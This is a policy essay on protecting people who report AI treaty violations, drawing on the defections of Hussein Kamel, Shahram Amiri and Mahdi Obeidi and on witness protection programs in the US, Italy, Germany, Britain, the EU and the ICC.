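### Kamel's flight to Jordan

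Kamel was Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law, a four-star general and the minister in charge of military industry. For long periods he had supervised the nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs that the UN Security Council banned after the 1991 Gulf War. He left Baghdad by car on August 7, 1995, and reached Amman, Jordan, the next day. *Turmoil in Iraq* (Baram, 1995) puts the number of his companions at about thirty, including his brother Saddam Kamel, the brothers' wives, Raghad and Rana, both daughters of Saddam Hussein, and the couples' children. The border guards let the convoy through in under fifteen minutes because Kamel was the second most powerful man in Iraq.

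Baram thinks the main reason Kamel defected was a family feud, above all his rivalry with Saddam's son Uday, who had begun to take over weapons production. Kamel told the press that he objected to Saddam's refusal to cooperate fully with UN inspectors. Iraqi intelligence officers believed that King Hussein of Jordan had planned the escape with the Americans. Most of the evidence in their internal report, available in translation as the Wilson Center's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service on the Defection* (1995), was coincidence, such as military exercises nearby at the time.

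The king granted asylum. When Uday came to Amman to demand the fugitives back, he was refused in a ten-minute meeting. It is unclear whether the wives had chosen to leave. According to The Independent's *Saddam's family*, they said that their husbands had told them the trip was a holiday, and that they learned the truth from Kamel's press conference. They may have said this to protect themselves in Iraq.

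### What Iraq disclosed before he talked

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for disarming Iraq of everything except its nuclear program. Iraq had threatened to stop cooperating with UNSCOM on August 31 unless the Security Council moved toward lifting sanctions. In July, Iraq had admitted that it once made biological agents, but on August 4 it still denied putting them into weapons.

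The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes what Iraq did after Kamel left. On August 13 Iraq's oil minister invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, back to Baghdad and blamed Kamel for hiding information. The next day Iraq dropped the ultimatum. On August 17 its officials admitted that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

Ekeus complained publicly on August 20 that he still had not received any documents. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, the oil minister asked him to stop at a farm that, according to the minister, had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house the inspectors found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks and banned components. Cockburn put the number at 147, and the boxes held well over half a million pages. Iraqi officials later admitted that a "high authority" had told weapons sites in 1991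 to pack their important documents for the security services, which makes it hard to believe that Kamel had hidden the boxes on his own.

The papers helped inspectors get more admissions from Iraq. Confronted with them, Iraqi officials acknowledged a much larger program to make the nerve agent VX. Iraq also told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, about a crash program in 1990 to divert reactor fuel for a bomb, according to a United Nations (1995) report on the agency's work.

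All of this began before any inspector had interviewed Kamel. Iraq's leaders apparently assumed he would tell everything and decided to disclose it first. So an insider's departure can produce evidence by itself, if the government knows the person has gone and cannot tell what they took. But Iraq also badly wanted sanctions lifted, and Kamel knew about every program. A government that lost a cooling engineer would have much less to fear, and might move the chips instead of disclosing them.

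### The interview in Amman

Inspectors met Kamel for about three hours on the evening of August 22. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) lists the participants as Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA, Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM, and an interpreter from the king's court. The host government therefore had someone in the room, and a source with secrets to keep from that government would have had to accept or refuse the arrangement.

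Kamel confirmed that Iraq had developed its uranium centrifuges at Rashdiya, a site it was still concealing. He said anthrax had been the main focus of the biological program, and that Saddam's special guards were hiding two missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear program. Zifferero showed him a document about Iraqi nuclear work that somebody had supposedly sent him. Kamel called it a forgery, citing mistakes in its first phrase and date, and Zifferero said the IAEA had reached the same conclusion.

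His most important statement was that Iraq had kept blueprints and molds but no weapons. "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," he said. Later evidence fits this reasonably well. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit* reported that by 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the CIA's search for Iraqi weapons, had found no sign that Iraq restarted its nuclear program or produced chemical or germ agents for weapons after 1991.

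In 1995, though, the inspectors could not have ended their investigation on Kamel's word alone. He told them that Iraq had destroyed its weapons after inspections began, then moments later that it had done so before. He denied the existence of the crash program that Iraqi officials had just described. He also said there had been no flight tests of chemical warheads, or perhaps one he had forgotten, but by the end of September the inspectors had learned of three. Some of these errors may be ordinary lapses of memory, but he also had a reputation to protect. He dismissed as a joke the accusation that he was the one who had hidden the programs.

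### The pardon

Four days after arriving, Kamel called for the overthrow of the Iraqi government. He had no plans to live quietly under another name and expected other exiles to follow him, but most refused. The Roanoke Times reported that they saw him as another Saddam because he had helped crush the regime's opponents, and that the Americans dropped him because they found his information unremarkable. An intelligence service looking for current secrets may have valued him less than the inspectors did, which could explain why the Americans were unimpressed even though his departure had just yielded half a million pages.

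Jordan's support weakened too. Kamel depended on the king for asylum, but many Jordanians objected to the king's stance, and the country relied on Iraqi oil. According to Baram, senior officials soon implied that Kamel could no longer attack the Iraqi government from Jordan.

By early 1996 Kamel was asking Saddam for forgiveness. The Wilson Center's *Hussein, Kamel al-Majid*, a catalogue of captured Iraqi files, lists two handwritten letters in which he explained why he had left and addressed the accusation that he had spied for America. An old associate of Saddam's who had been governor of Tikrit traveled between Baghdad and Amman and apparently brought the assurances Kamel wanted. Raghad reportedly helped arrange the return, according to The Spokesman-Review. On February 19 Kamel told a French news agency that he would soon go home and that the decision was his own.

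The Irish Times' *Saddam pardons Kamel defectors to Jordan* reported that Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council, the country's highest governing body, had announced that it had pardoned Kamel and would treat him as an ordinary citizen. But the previous August, Kamel's uncle, Ali Hassan al-Majid, had declared on television that the family unanimously permitted the spilling of Kamel's blood, which in tribal terms meant that anyone could kill him without fear of revenge. The council's pardon did not bind the clan, or at least the government could claim that it didn't.

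The brothers drove back on Tuesday, February 20, with their families and an entourage. Their wives divorced them on Thursday. On Friday armed clan members stormed their house and killed them, according to the Iraqi News Agency, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Defectors Reported Slain by Family After Return to Iraq*. Their father and another brother also died in the attack.

Who ordered the killings is still disputed. Raghad called it "a clan decision" in an interview for Al Arabiya's *Raghad Saddam Hussein reveals her father's feud with her husband Hussein Kamel* (2021), but according to other reports, Saddam gave the order himself. The captured files include a report on the role of a force from Iraq's General Security Directorate, so the state was probably involved.

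### Amiri's two stories

Amiri disappeared in 2009 while on a pilgrimage in Saudi Arabia. His wife and young son were in Iran. A year later he appeared in online videos from the United States. In one, he said the CIA had kidnapped him. In another soon after, he said he had come of his own free will to study and desperately missed his son, according to a New York Times account that Snopes (2016) quotes. He then walked into the Pakistani embassy in Washington and asked to go home.

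Amiri landed in Tehran on July 15, 2010. Officials gave him a hero's welcome, and Iranian television showed him holding his son. Iran publicly treated him as the victim of an American abduction, while American officials insisted that he had defected willingly.

Amiri then vanished from public view. In August 2016 a spokesman for Iran's judiciary announced that the state had hanged him for passing secrets to the United States. The Jordan Times' *Iran says it executed nuclear scientist in US spy mystery* (2016) noted that this was the state's first acknowledgment that it had detained and tried him. The spokesman described a long and careful trial and a review by the Supreme Court, but the trial was secret, so no outsider could check the evidence. Sources disagree on when he was arrested. Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016) dates his detention to his return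 in 2010, while Quartz places the arrest in 2011 and mentions reports of torture.

The American and Iranian governments eventually agreed that Amiri had given the Americans information, but they never agreed on how he got to America. His videos can't settle that question, because he had reason to fear both governments when he made them. Some people suspected that he had been a double agent all along. His execution makes that less likely, though a government can also hang its own agent after it stops trusting him. It is unclear what the CIA paid him, and whether he went back because he missed his family or because someone had threatened them. Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016) also left open why he returned.

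The engineer would need different help depending on whether she is homesick or the security service is threatening her parents. A program might ease homesickness with safe calls and, eventually, a reunion in a third country. But if the service is threatening her parents, each call gives it another chance to pressure her. Nobody can be sure from a single tearful conversation which is happening.

### Obeidi, who stayed

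Mahdi Obeidi ran the Iraqi centrifuge program that Kamel described in Amman. In 1991 he buried the program's designs and several key parts in a barrel in his garden. The CIA's *The Bomb in My Garden*, a review of Obeidi's memoir, repeats his account that Kamel had ordered him to keep them. Kamel told the inspectors in 1995 that blueprints survived on microfiche and that weapons staff had taken documents home, but he did not mention such an order.

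IAEA inspectors interviewed Obeidi several times, most recently in 2002, the year the Security Council gave inspectors the power to take scientists and their families abroad. The CIA (2003) said he never told them about the barrel. David Kay, a former UN inspector, told CNN that normal inspections could not have found it (The Washington Times, 2003).

Obeidi came forward only after the American invasion had removed the government he feared. By then he feared the Americans, because he was number 66 on their classified list of wanted Iraqis. He used a satellite phone to reach David Albright, a former IAEA inspector in Washington, who helped him trade the barrel for refuge. In August 2003 the CIA flew Obeidi and eight relatives to the United States and housed all nine in three adjoining apartments in a Virginia suburb.

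Before the war, American officials had presented a set of aluminum tubes as evidence of an Iraqi nuclear program. Obeidi consistently told the CIA that the tubes had nothing to do with a nuclear program, according to Talking Points Memo's *Remember Mahdi Obeidi*. The agency may not have wanted to hear this, but it still resettled him.

When the Los Angeles Times interviewed him in 2004, he was spending his time riding a mountain bike, playing with his grandchildren and trying to patent some of his old research. He said he was living on money he brought from Iraq while he looked for work. He had signed an agreement not to discuss the CIA's role. He kept his own name, so he could still claim his degrees and put it on a book.

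### Why two returned and one did not

| | Kamel | Amiri | Obeidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Took his wife and children, perhaps without the wife's informed consent | Left his wife and son in Iran | Eight relatives joined him |
| Status in host country | Asylum, dependent on the king's support | Unclear; American officials called him a willing defector | CIA-sponsored resettlement under a signed agreement |
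| Money | Host support unclear; Iraq accused him of stealing $8.7 million | Unclear | Lived on his own savings while seeking work |
| Usefulness after debriefing | The Americans reportedly lost interest, and exiles rejected him | Unclear | Had handed over his main evidence; still looking for work a year later |
| Contact with home | Letters, a go-between and a promised pardon | Unclear before his return | Unclear; the government he had served was gone |

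Relatives left behind are the most plausible reason for Amiri's return, since he spoke of his son himself. But Kamel went back even though his wife and children were with him, so moving the whole household doesn't guarantee that a defector will stay, particularly if some of its members never agreed to go. Saddam had sent his own wife to persuade their daughters to come home, and Raghad's reported role in arranging the return suggests that the family pressure worked. Program staff should talk to each adult alone before departure, because the engineer's partner might refuse to go, and it is much better to learn that while everyone is still safe at home.

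Loss of purpose also helps to explain Kamel's decision to go home. Obeidi stayed even though he had no job either, but he wanted a laboratory and a patent, while Kamel wanted to run a country. Baghdad also no longer had a government that could offer Obeidi a pardon or threaten him through his family, so we can't tell from his case whether he would have resisted either one.

Both men seem to have believed they would be safe at home. Kamel had a public pardon, and Amiri's claim that he had been kidnapped gave Iran a reason to receive him as a victim. A protection officer could tell a homesick source about both men, and should add that Amiri's welcome looked genuine at first.

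Three cases cannot show how often defectors go home, or how much a reunited family or a steady job reduces the risk. These men are well known because their stories were dramatic, while people who settle quietly under new names rarely make the news. Kamel is a poor test of relocation because he lived openly in a neighboring capital and gave press conferences. The evidence that Obeidi had settled comes from an interview about fourteen months after his family arrived. By comparison, Kamel stayed only six months before going home, and Amiri about a year.

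## National witness protection programs in the United States and Europe

Witness protection programs relocate far more people than intelligence services do, so their records are a better guide to how relocation usually goes. The American program has protected about 19,300 witnesses and relatives since 1971, according to the U.S. Marshals Service's *Facts and Figures 2026* (2025). Clair George put the number of defectors in the CIA's program at about 750 in the late 1980s.

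The engineer could join the American program only as a witness in a criminal case. Suppose she has reached the United States and a federal prosecutor wants her delivery records for a case against the smugglers who shipped the chips.

### How a witness gets into the American program

Congress authorized the federal witness protection program in 1970 and tightened its rules in 1984. Within the Justice Department, the Criminal Division's Office of Enforcement Operations decides who gets in, the Marshals Service protects people outside prison, and the Bureau of Prisons protects witnesses who are serving sentences.

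The prosecutor starts with a written request. *Procedures for Securing Witness Protection*, an archived Justice Department guide for prosecutors, requires the witness's identity and criminal record, the defendants' names, and an explanation of why the case is important. It also requires a realistic trial date, a specific description of the danger, and an explanation of why each witness in the case is "essential and unique". A prosecutor could not complete this request for a treaty inspection, which has no defendants and no trial. The engineer's photographs of the data center would support a request only if they helped convict the smugglers.

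Next, the investigative agency sponsoring the witness writes two assessments. The threat assessment covers the danger to the witness, and the risk assessment covers the danger the witness might pose to the public. Every candidate over 18 also has a psychological evaluation, according to the Justice Department's *Release Form*. Federal law adds other considerations, such as whether prosecutors could get similar testimony elsewhere and whether a move would separate a child from a parent who stays behind. The engineer has no criminal record and would probably pass easily. But the assessors would have to consider that a foreign security service looking for her could endanger her new neighbors too.

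The U.S. Marshals Service's *Witness Security 2024* (2023) lists four bodies that vet each candidate: the sponsoring agency, the local U.S. attorney, the Marshals and the Office of Enforcement Operations, which makes the final decision. The Marshals interview the candidate, explain what life in the program is like and recommend for or against admission.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *United States Marshals Service Administration of the Witness Security Program* (2005) reports that in fiscal year 2003 the interviews took, on average, nearly twice as long as the Marshals' own policy allowed. The investigative agency has to protect the witness, and pay for that protection, until the interview is over. The auditors found no case in which the delay had led to harm, and the Office of Enforcement Operations can admit people immediately in an emergency.

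A smaller scheme, the Emergency Witness Assistance Program, pays for transport, temporary housing and care of children or elderly relatives for up to 30 days. The Justice Department's *FY 2027 President's Budget Submission Fees and Expenses of Witnesses* describes it as help for people who might otherwise be too frightened to testify. It would suit the engineer if she needed somewhere to stay while officials considered her application, provided they decided within 30 days.

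### What the witness promises and receives

In the memorandum of understanding, the witness promises to testify, commit no crimes, avoid detection, and keep the program informed of their activities and address. They must also disclose their debts and custody obligations and keep meeting them, because Congress did not want people to escape creditors or former spouses by disappearing. For example, an engineer who reported AI violations could not use the program to take her children away from another parent with legal custody.

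The Marshals then move the household to a new area. They guard witnesses around the clock only where the danger is high, such as at a trial. The rest of the time the household has no guards, and its safety depends on nobody knowing who its members are.

In one mistake described in the 2005 audit, the Marshals sent two unrelated participants to the same city, where they met by chance in a convenience store and recognized each other. Neither was harmed, but one had to move again. The auditors concluded that checking the two people's backgrounds more closely would have prevented this. They also urged the Marshals to use secure communications equipment more often, so that witnesses could talk to prosecutors without returning to the place they had fled. Some offices already had the equipment but rarely used it. Someone who reports AI violations would need a similar way to communicate securely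 from a distance, since inspectors are likely to have questions for months after she leaves.

Participants typically receive new names and matching documents. The auditors found that the Marshals had "significant problems" getting immigration papers for foreign participants, and had no formal agreement with the immigration agency to supply the papers on time or ensure its staff kept them confidential. Viktor Gundarev had the same complaint about the CIA.

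Getting identity documents back is also hard. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Handling of Known or Suspected Terrorists* (2017) found that the Marshals had no adequate system for tracking the identity documents they issued or collected. One former participant kept using both the old and new names for years after removal from the program, and drew benefits under each.

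The government pays for housing, food, medical and dental care, the move and the cost of finding work. The Marshals must help a witness obtain "one reasonable job opportunity", according to the Justice Department's *Witness Services*, another archived guide. They also help with housing and arrange counseling for people who are severely troubled. In 2005, local inspectors provided most of the job help, though they had many other duties and were not necessarily skilled in employment counseling. Auditors recommended hiring an employment specialist at headquarters. A cooling engineer who could not mention her degree might need that specialist's help more than physical protection.

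A household receives assistance until it can support itself, and then it leaves the active program. People can also leave by choice, and officials can remove them for breaking the rules. American protected witnesses have limited rights to complain about being removed. People who leave don't normally go back to their old name or city, but someone who is recognized ten years later may have to persuade the Marshals to take the case again.

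### Numbers and cost

The program has been admitting fewer people. The 2005 audit shows the "witness population" growing from 15,229 in 1995 to 17,108 in 2003. This figure is evidently a running total of everyone ever admitted, because it matches the audit's count of witnesses and relatives since the program began. On that reading, about 235 people joined each year. The U.S. Marshals Service's *2018 Witness Security* gives a total of 18,865, and eight annual editions later the total is about 19,300. That is an increase of only about 55 people a year, including relatives.

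These estimates depend on uncertain totals. Justice Department officials told the inspector general that they did not know how many people had ever been in the program, and that the published numbers were their best estimates. The 2017 estimates were more than 8,700 witnesses and 9,900 relatives and associates, or slightly more than one relative or associate per witness. The engineer's household of six would be almost three times the average size.

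Far fewer people are under protection at any one time than have ever joined the program. About 700 people were active participants in May 2012, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Interim Report on the Department of Justice's Handling of Known or Suspected* (2013). Roughly 120 people a year had joined over the previous decade, so a typical participant may have stayed active for about six years. The estimate is crude, partly because the yearly figure includes prisoners and the 700 does not.

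For fiscal year 2026, the Justice Department received $90.4 million and 245 staff positions for the Marshals' witness protection work. A separate account provides $47.6 million for witnesses' living costs, moves and documents, and for the safe houses where they stay before and during trials. The total of about $138 million would average around $197,000 per person for 700 people. If the caseload has shrunk along with the intake, to perhaps 300, the average would be over $400,000.

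Both averages include spending on armored vehicles, a secure computer network and some witnesses in the District of Columbia's local courts, so they don't measure the cost of protecting one more family. Much of the cost is fixed, so a seventh household in a city that already has an inspector would cost far less than the first. A new program for people who report AI violations, with six people a year and no existing offices, would have to spread its fixed costs over very few people.

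In 2003, witness inspectors spent 49,577 hours guarding officials unconnected to the program, almost double the 2001 figure. That equals the work of about 24 full-time staff, at an agency with 135 operational positions for witness protection. The 2027 budget request would add 11 positions to the witness protection line, but the Justice Department assigns all 11 to immigration enforcement. The rest of the proposed program increase is for vehicles and protective equipment.

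### Whether anyone who followed the rules has been killed

The U.S. Marshals Service says on its *Witness Security* page that no participant who followed the program's guidelines has ever been harmed or killed. Another version of the claim on the same page covers only those "under the active protection" of the Marshals. That is a much smaller group, since about 700 people were active in 2012, while more than 18,000 had been admitted since 1971.

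The Marshals' claim applies only to witnesses who followed the program's guidelines, which excludes many of the deaths one would expect. Brenda Paz, a teenage informant against the gang MS-13, left the program in 2003, and gang members stabbed her to death in Virginia a few weeks later. Her murder does not contradict the claim, because she had gone back to the people she was hiding from. But it is foreseeable that some witnesses in any program will be lonely enough to do that, and a family deciding whether to enter would want to know how often it happens.

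In 2005, the Marshals' computer system could not give auditors reliable data on participants' deaths. The auditors confirmed only one security breach caused by the Marshals, which involved a meeting in a convenience store. They received other allegations, but the case files were too poor to confirm or refute them. They attributed further breaches to participants' own behavior.

So the claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. The program very likely saved lives, since many witnesses had violent enemies who knew their old addresses. The Marshals' record is weaker evidence of how well relocation protects people from a hostile government. A drug gang has to find a witness through relatives, gossip and bribery, whereas a state can also use its intelligence service, its embassies and its power over everyone the witness left behind.

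Either kind of enemy could try to bribe the program's employees, and the program depends on their silence. At the start of the 2005 audit, 68% of the secrecy agreements signed by full-time witness protection employees lacked the required second signature, so the government could not prove that those employees had been briefed on their duties. In about nine months, eleven inspectors, nearly a tenth of the total, left for better-paid posts elsewhere in the agency. Each presumably still knew where some participants lived.

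In 2005 the Marshals sent questionnaires to 300 participants. Of the 168 who responded, 153 said the security measures were adequate, and 133 said they would enter the program again knowing what they now knew. Because the Marshals chose whom to ask and counted the answers, the survey provides little information about people who had left or stopped cooperating. Even in this selected group, about one in five respondents did not say they would enter again.

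### Witnesses who commit new crimes

Most witnesses in the American program have been criminals themselves, which is why it has such elaborate risk assessments and why its mistakes sometimes harm the public. Marion Pruett, a bank robber whom the Marshals had relocated, murdered several people in 1981. When Congress rewrote the law in 1984, it created a fund for victims of crimes committed by protected witnesses, which can pay a victim's estate up to $50,000 for a death.

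The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in 1984 that about 21% of participants in the U.S. witness protection program had been arrested within two years of admission. The estimate predates the psychological evaluations and stricter screening that Congress introduced that year, and it would be a poor forecast for engineers with no criminal past.

Removing a dangerous participant can take too long. According to the 2017 audit, the Marshals asked four times in nine months to expel a man accused of sexually assaulting five people, three of them minors, over eight years, but the Office of Enforcement Operations delayed his removal. In such cases, officials must weigh the danger to neighbors against the original threat to the witness, who would be exposed to it again after expulsion. There is no reason to expect this dilemma often with people who report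 AI violations, but it would eventually arise in a program that took in whole families.

The 2013 audit is more relevant to someone from a hostile state. It found that the program had given new names to known or suspected terrorists without telling the officials who maintain the terrorist watchlist. Some of them were barred from commercial flights under their old names but flew anyway with the program's approval. The Justice Department replied that no terrorism-linked witness had committed an act of terrorism after entering the program. It has since shared the new names with the watchlist center and the FBI.

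FBI officials said the delay arose because the agencies couldn't agree on how many people should see the information, although the Office of Enforcement Operations was willing to share it. Each additional person who sees it could betray a witness. A new identity for someone who reports AI violations would pose the same problem, since immigration, intelligence and police agencies would all have some reason to know it.

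An applicant may also be a spy. In June 2009 an inspector reported that he believed one participant was gathering intelligence for militant groups on the program's procedures. The FBI did not hear about it until February 2012. Program staff thought the suspicion rested more on opinion than on fact, and they may have been right. But a government that wanted to learn how other countries hide people who report AI violations could send one of its own engineers with genuine photographs of a site it was willing to give up.

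The public gets testimony in return for these risks. An older version of *Witness Security*, the U.S. Marshals Service's public page, credited protected witnesses with an 89% conviction rate. This is weaker evidence for the program than it seems, because most federal defendants are convicted anyway, usually after pleading guilty, and prosecutors save the program for cases they consider important. The better argument for the program is that some cases could not have gone to court at all without testimony from a frightened insider.

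### Italy's separate rules for innocent witnesses

Italy created its program in 1991 to persuade mafiosi to talk. In 2001 it separated two groups that the American program handles under one set of rules: "collaborators of justice," who took part in the crimes they describe, and "witnesses of justice," who saw or suffered a crime without taking part, such as a shopkeeper who reports extortion. In 2018 parliament passed a separate law for the witnesses.

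Like the shopkeeper, the engineer has done nothing wrong, has a profession and a home to lose, and needs no reduction in a prison sentence. The rules for Italian collaborators would make little sense for her. Collaborators must disclose everything important they know within 180 days, and must normally serve at least a quarter of their sentence before they can receive prison benefits.

The law for innocent witnesses deals mostly with what they lose. The state must try to keep the family's standard of living from falling below its previous level. It can provide a lump sum to start again, buy property the family had to leave, and offer a job in public administration. It should protect people in their home area and move them only if other measures would not be enough. Protection at home would be useless to an engineer whose own government is the threat, but the promise about living standards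 is close to what she needs and much more generous than one reasonable job opportunity.

In Italy, prosecutors propose people for protection, but a central commission at the Interior Ministry decides. A junior minister chairs the commission, and its members include magistrates and police officials. Relatives who live with the witness can join the program, as can others who are in danger because of their relationship with the witness. Families usually receive cover documents. A permanent change of identity, under rules from 1993, is exceptional.

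Italy's program is also much larger than the American one relative to population. In mid-2016 it covered about 1,300 collaborators, 80 innocent witnesses and more than 5,000 relatives. That is roughly nine times the American caseload of 2012, in a country with a fifth of the people, though the ratio is not exact because the definitions differ. Much of the gap comes from relatives, since each Italian collaborator brought almost four, compared with about one for each American witness. The relatives need protection because the mafia tends to punish whole families, and a security service might well do the same to the engineer's parents.

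Lea Garofalo's case shows the danger of tying protection to the value of testimony. She grew up in a family of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, and entered the program with her daughter in 2002 after telling prosecutors about the group. In 2006 officials removed her because they considered her contribution insignificant. She won her place back in an administrative court, but she no longer trusted the program and gave up protection in 2009. Her former partner had her killed in Milan that November. Someone who reports an AI violation could also be judged unhelpful if the tip leads to an empty site, while remaining in just as much danger.

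### Germany and Britain

Germany's 2001 witness protection statute is narrower and leaves more to the police. It covers people if investigators would have little hope of solving a case or finding a suspect without their information. They must also be suitable for protection, willing to accept it, and in danger because they are willing to testify. Relatives and others close to them qualify if they are in danger too.

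In Germany, protection units in the federal and state police forces make the decisions, but they need the prosecutor's agreement while the criminal case is open. Protection continues after the trial if the person is still in danger. A protected person can receive a temporary cover identity, with documents issued by ordinary public offices, which the police take back when it is no longer needed. The system is designed on the assumption that many people will return to their own names. That would help an engineer who wanted to use her degrees again, provided that the government she had exposed eventually stopped pursuing her.

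Britain is the most flexible about who qualifies. Under the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005, as amended in 2014, a person must be at risk from someone else's criminal conduct but does not have to be a witness. The engineer could meet that test even if nobody prosecuted the officials who hid the data center. However, she would have to be ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom, so the law could help her only after she had left her country and settled there.

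A British police chief or the head of the National Crime Agency can decide to protect someone. They must weigh the danger, the cost, the person's ability to adjust to a new life and, for a witness, the importance of the case. Since 2013 the agency has coordinated a national protection service that regional police units provide. Revealing someone's protection arrangements or new identity is a crime if it could endanger them. Protected people may make false statements about their past solely to keep the arrangements secret. Without that rule, applying for a job under a cover identity could be fraud.

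| | Who can qualify | Who decides | New identity | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Witnesses in organized crime or other serious cases | Office of Enforcement Operations in the Justice Department | Typical | Immediate family and close associates in danger |
| Italy | Collaborators and innocent witnesses, under separate rules | Central commission at the Interior Ministry | Cover documents; permanent change in exceptional cases | Household members and others in danger |
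| Germany | People whose information investigators could hardly replace | Police protection unit, with the prosecutor's agreement during the case | Temporary cover identity | Relatives and close associates in danger |
| Britain | Residents at risk from others' criminal conduct | Police chief or head of the National Crime Agency | Possible, with criminal penalties for exposure | Family and household members |

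Numbers and costs are easiest to find in Italy, where the interior minister must report to parliament on the program every six months. In Germany each police force handles its own cases, so no single budget line covers them all. The British agency is exempt from the country's freedom of information law. Names must stay secret, but Italy's reports suggest that a government can publish totals without revealing them.

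### Common standards

Article 24 of the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (2000) requires each member to take "appropriate measures within its means" to protect witnesses, but does not specify how much to spend. These measures can include relocating witnesses and limiting disclosure of their identity or whereabouts. Members must also consider agreements to relocate each other's witnesses, but need not conclude any.

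The UN Convention against Corruption (2003) has similar terms for witnesses in Article 32. Article 33 covers people who report corruption, whether or not they become witnesses. Like UNAFEI's advice on whistleblowers, it only calls on governments to consider protecting them. An engineer who could show that officials took bribes to hide the data center might become a witness under Article 32. If her evidence showed only that they had broken an AI agreement, neither article would apply.

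The Council of Europe adopted a recommendation on the intimidation of witnesses in 1997 and followed it with Recommendation Rec(2005)9, which it replaced with the current version in 2022. UNODC's manual of good practices offers similar advice to governments worldwide. Both are guidance, so a witness whom a state refuses to admit to its protection program cannot sue under either one. European human rights law may still require the authorities to protect someone whose life they know is in danger.

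Europol, the EU's police agency, has coordinated a network of national witness protection units since 2000, so that the head of one unit knows whom to call in another. These contacts matter because a relocation request contains the information that the witness's enemies want, and many more people would see it if it were sent through a foreign ministry.

### Why the European Union has no binding law

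EU governments adopted non-binding resolutions on witnesses in 1995 and on cooperating offenders in 1996. In 2007 the European Commission studied whether to propose a law harmonizing national programs and concluded that it was not yet advisable. The programs differed widely in whom they admitted and which authority ran them, and some countries had only minimal programs.

Under a shared witness protection law, large countries with many hiding places would probably receive more witnesses than they sent, and would ask who was going to pay. Police chiefs also object that common procedures spread sensitive details to more people. At present, though, witnesses in cross-border cases can get very different protection depending on which country's prosecutor contacts them first. Minimum standards would remove some of these differences without forcing any state to accept a particular family.

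The European Commission announced new legislation on organized crime in ProtectEU, its internal security strategy of April 2025. Such a law could set common rules for relocating witnesses, but it would help people who report AI violations only if it reached beyond organized crime. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law against dismissal and other retaliation at work, but it does not provide for relocation.

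### Why small states send witnesses abroad

Some countries are too small to hide people in. Suppose 1,000 people know a witness by sight, and she comes across 2,000 strangers in her first year in a new town. If those 2,000 were a random sample of a country of 1.3 million people, about the population of Estonia, she could expect one or two of them to recognize her (2,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,300,000 ≈ 1.5). In a country of 340 million, the expected number would be about 0.006.

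The calculation understates the chance of recognition because people live near others who share their language or religion and work with people in the same trade. The two Americans met in the convenience store despite much longer odds. A small country may also have only one or two suitable cities and so few protection officers that a criminal group can learn their faces.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed in 2000 to cooperate in protecting witnesses. In May 2012 Austria, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia and other Central European countries signed a wider agreement at Štiřín, near Prague. Even with an agreement, the receiving state can usually still refuse any particular person.

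Arrangements of this kind give each government the work it can do best and limit the receiving state's costs. The sending state usually assesses the threat, discloses any criminal record, and pays the family's living costs. The receiving state finds the home, provides local documents and protection, and pays its own officers. It can ask the sending state to take the family back if the arrangement fails, for instance after a serious crime.

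Moving abroad creates other problems. An Estonian witness in Latvia is less likely to meet an old neighbor, but her accent may reveal where she is from. Her children have to change language as well as school. A larger country with an established Estonian community would be easier to live in, but someone looking for her would start with that community.

The engineer could not use any of these agreements in the ordinary way, because the government that would have to send her is the one she has exposed. A third country could act as the sending state if she had already reached it and its prosecutors wanted her evidence. Otherwise, someone else would have to pay her living costs and vouch for her to the receiving state. The clause on taking people back would also need to change, because only her own country would be obliged to accept her.

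## How the International Criminal Court relocates witnesses through states

The International Criminal Court (ICC) often has to protect people from their own governments, a task the agreements between national programs were not designed for. It tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other mass crimes, and some of the accused hold power in the country where the witnesses live. The Court can buy plane tickets and pay the first months' rent, but it needs a willing host state every time it moves a family abroad.

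### The legal basis

The Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, divides witness protection between the Court and its member states. Article 43(6) makes the Registrar, the Court's chief administrator, responsible for a unit now called the Victims and Witnesses Section. The section protects witnesses, victims who appear in court and anyone else whom a witness's testimony puts at risk, including relatives who never testify. Article 68 requires the whole Court to protect witnesses' safety, well-being, dignity and privacy without making the trial unfair to the accused.

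Article 93(1)(j) requires member states to comply with the Court's requests to protect victims and witnesses. In practice, states follow their own national procedures, and the Court describes its relocation agreements as voluntary, although a literal reading of the article might oblige a state to take in a family whenever the Court asked. The United Nations General Assembly has called on states with a duty to cooperate to help with protection and relocation, but it cannot make any of them accept a particular family.

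Rule 16 of the Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence lets the Registrar negotiate relocation agreements and keep them confidential. Rule 17 requires the section to draw up short-term and long-term protection plans and help people get medical and psychological care. Rule 18 requires it to treat prosecution and defence witnesses impartially and, where necessary, to keep the services for each side separate.

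Rules 87 and 88 let judges order protective measures for a hearing, such as a pseudonym, a distorted voice, or a psychologist sitting beside a traumatized witness. These measures mostly hide the witness from the public. The accused normally learns who the witnesses are before they testify, so some witnesses have to move before the trial starts.

### From referral to relocation

Prosecutors or defence lawyers refer a witness to the section, whose staff assess the danger and the witness's circumstances. They try local measures first, which might include changing the witness's daily routine, getting them a safer phone or moving them to another district for a while. In some countries, the Court has also run an emergency system in which a threatened witness can call at any hour and local partners will take them somewhere safe.

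If that isn't enough, the prosecution or the defence can apply to admit the witness to the Court's protection program. The Registrar considers the person's role in the case, whether the danger comes from that role, and whether the person agrees to join. Anyone admitted signs a protection agreement. The section then looks for a safe place within the country or the region, and moves a family farther away only if it finds none. A family in a neighboring country may keep speaking its language and find similar work, but the people threatening it can cross that border more easily.

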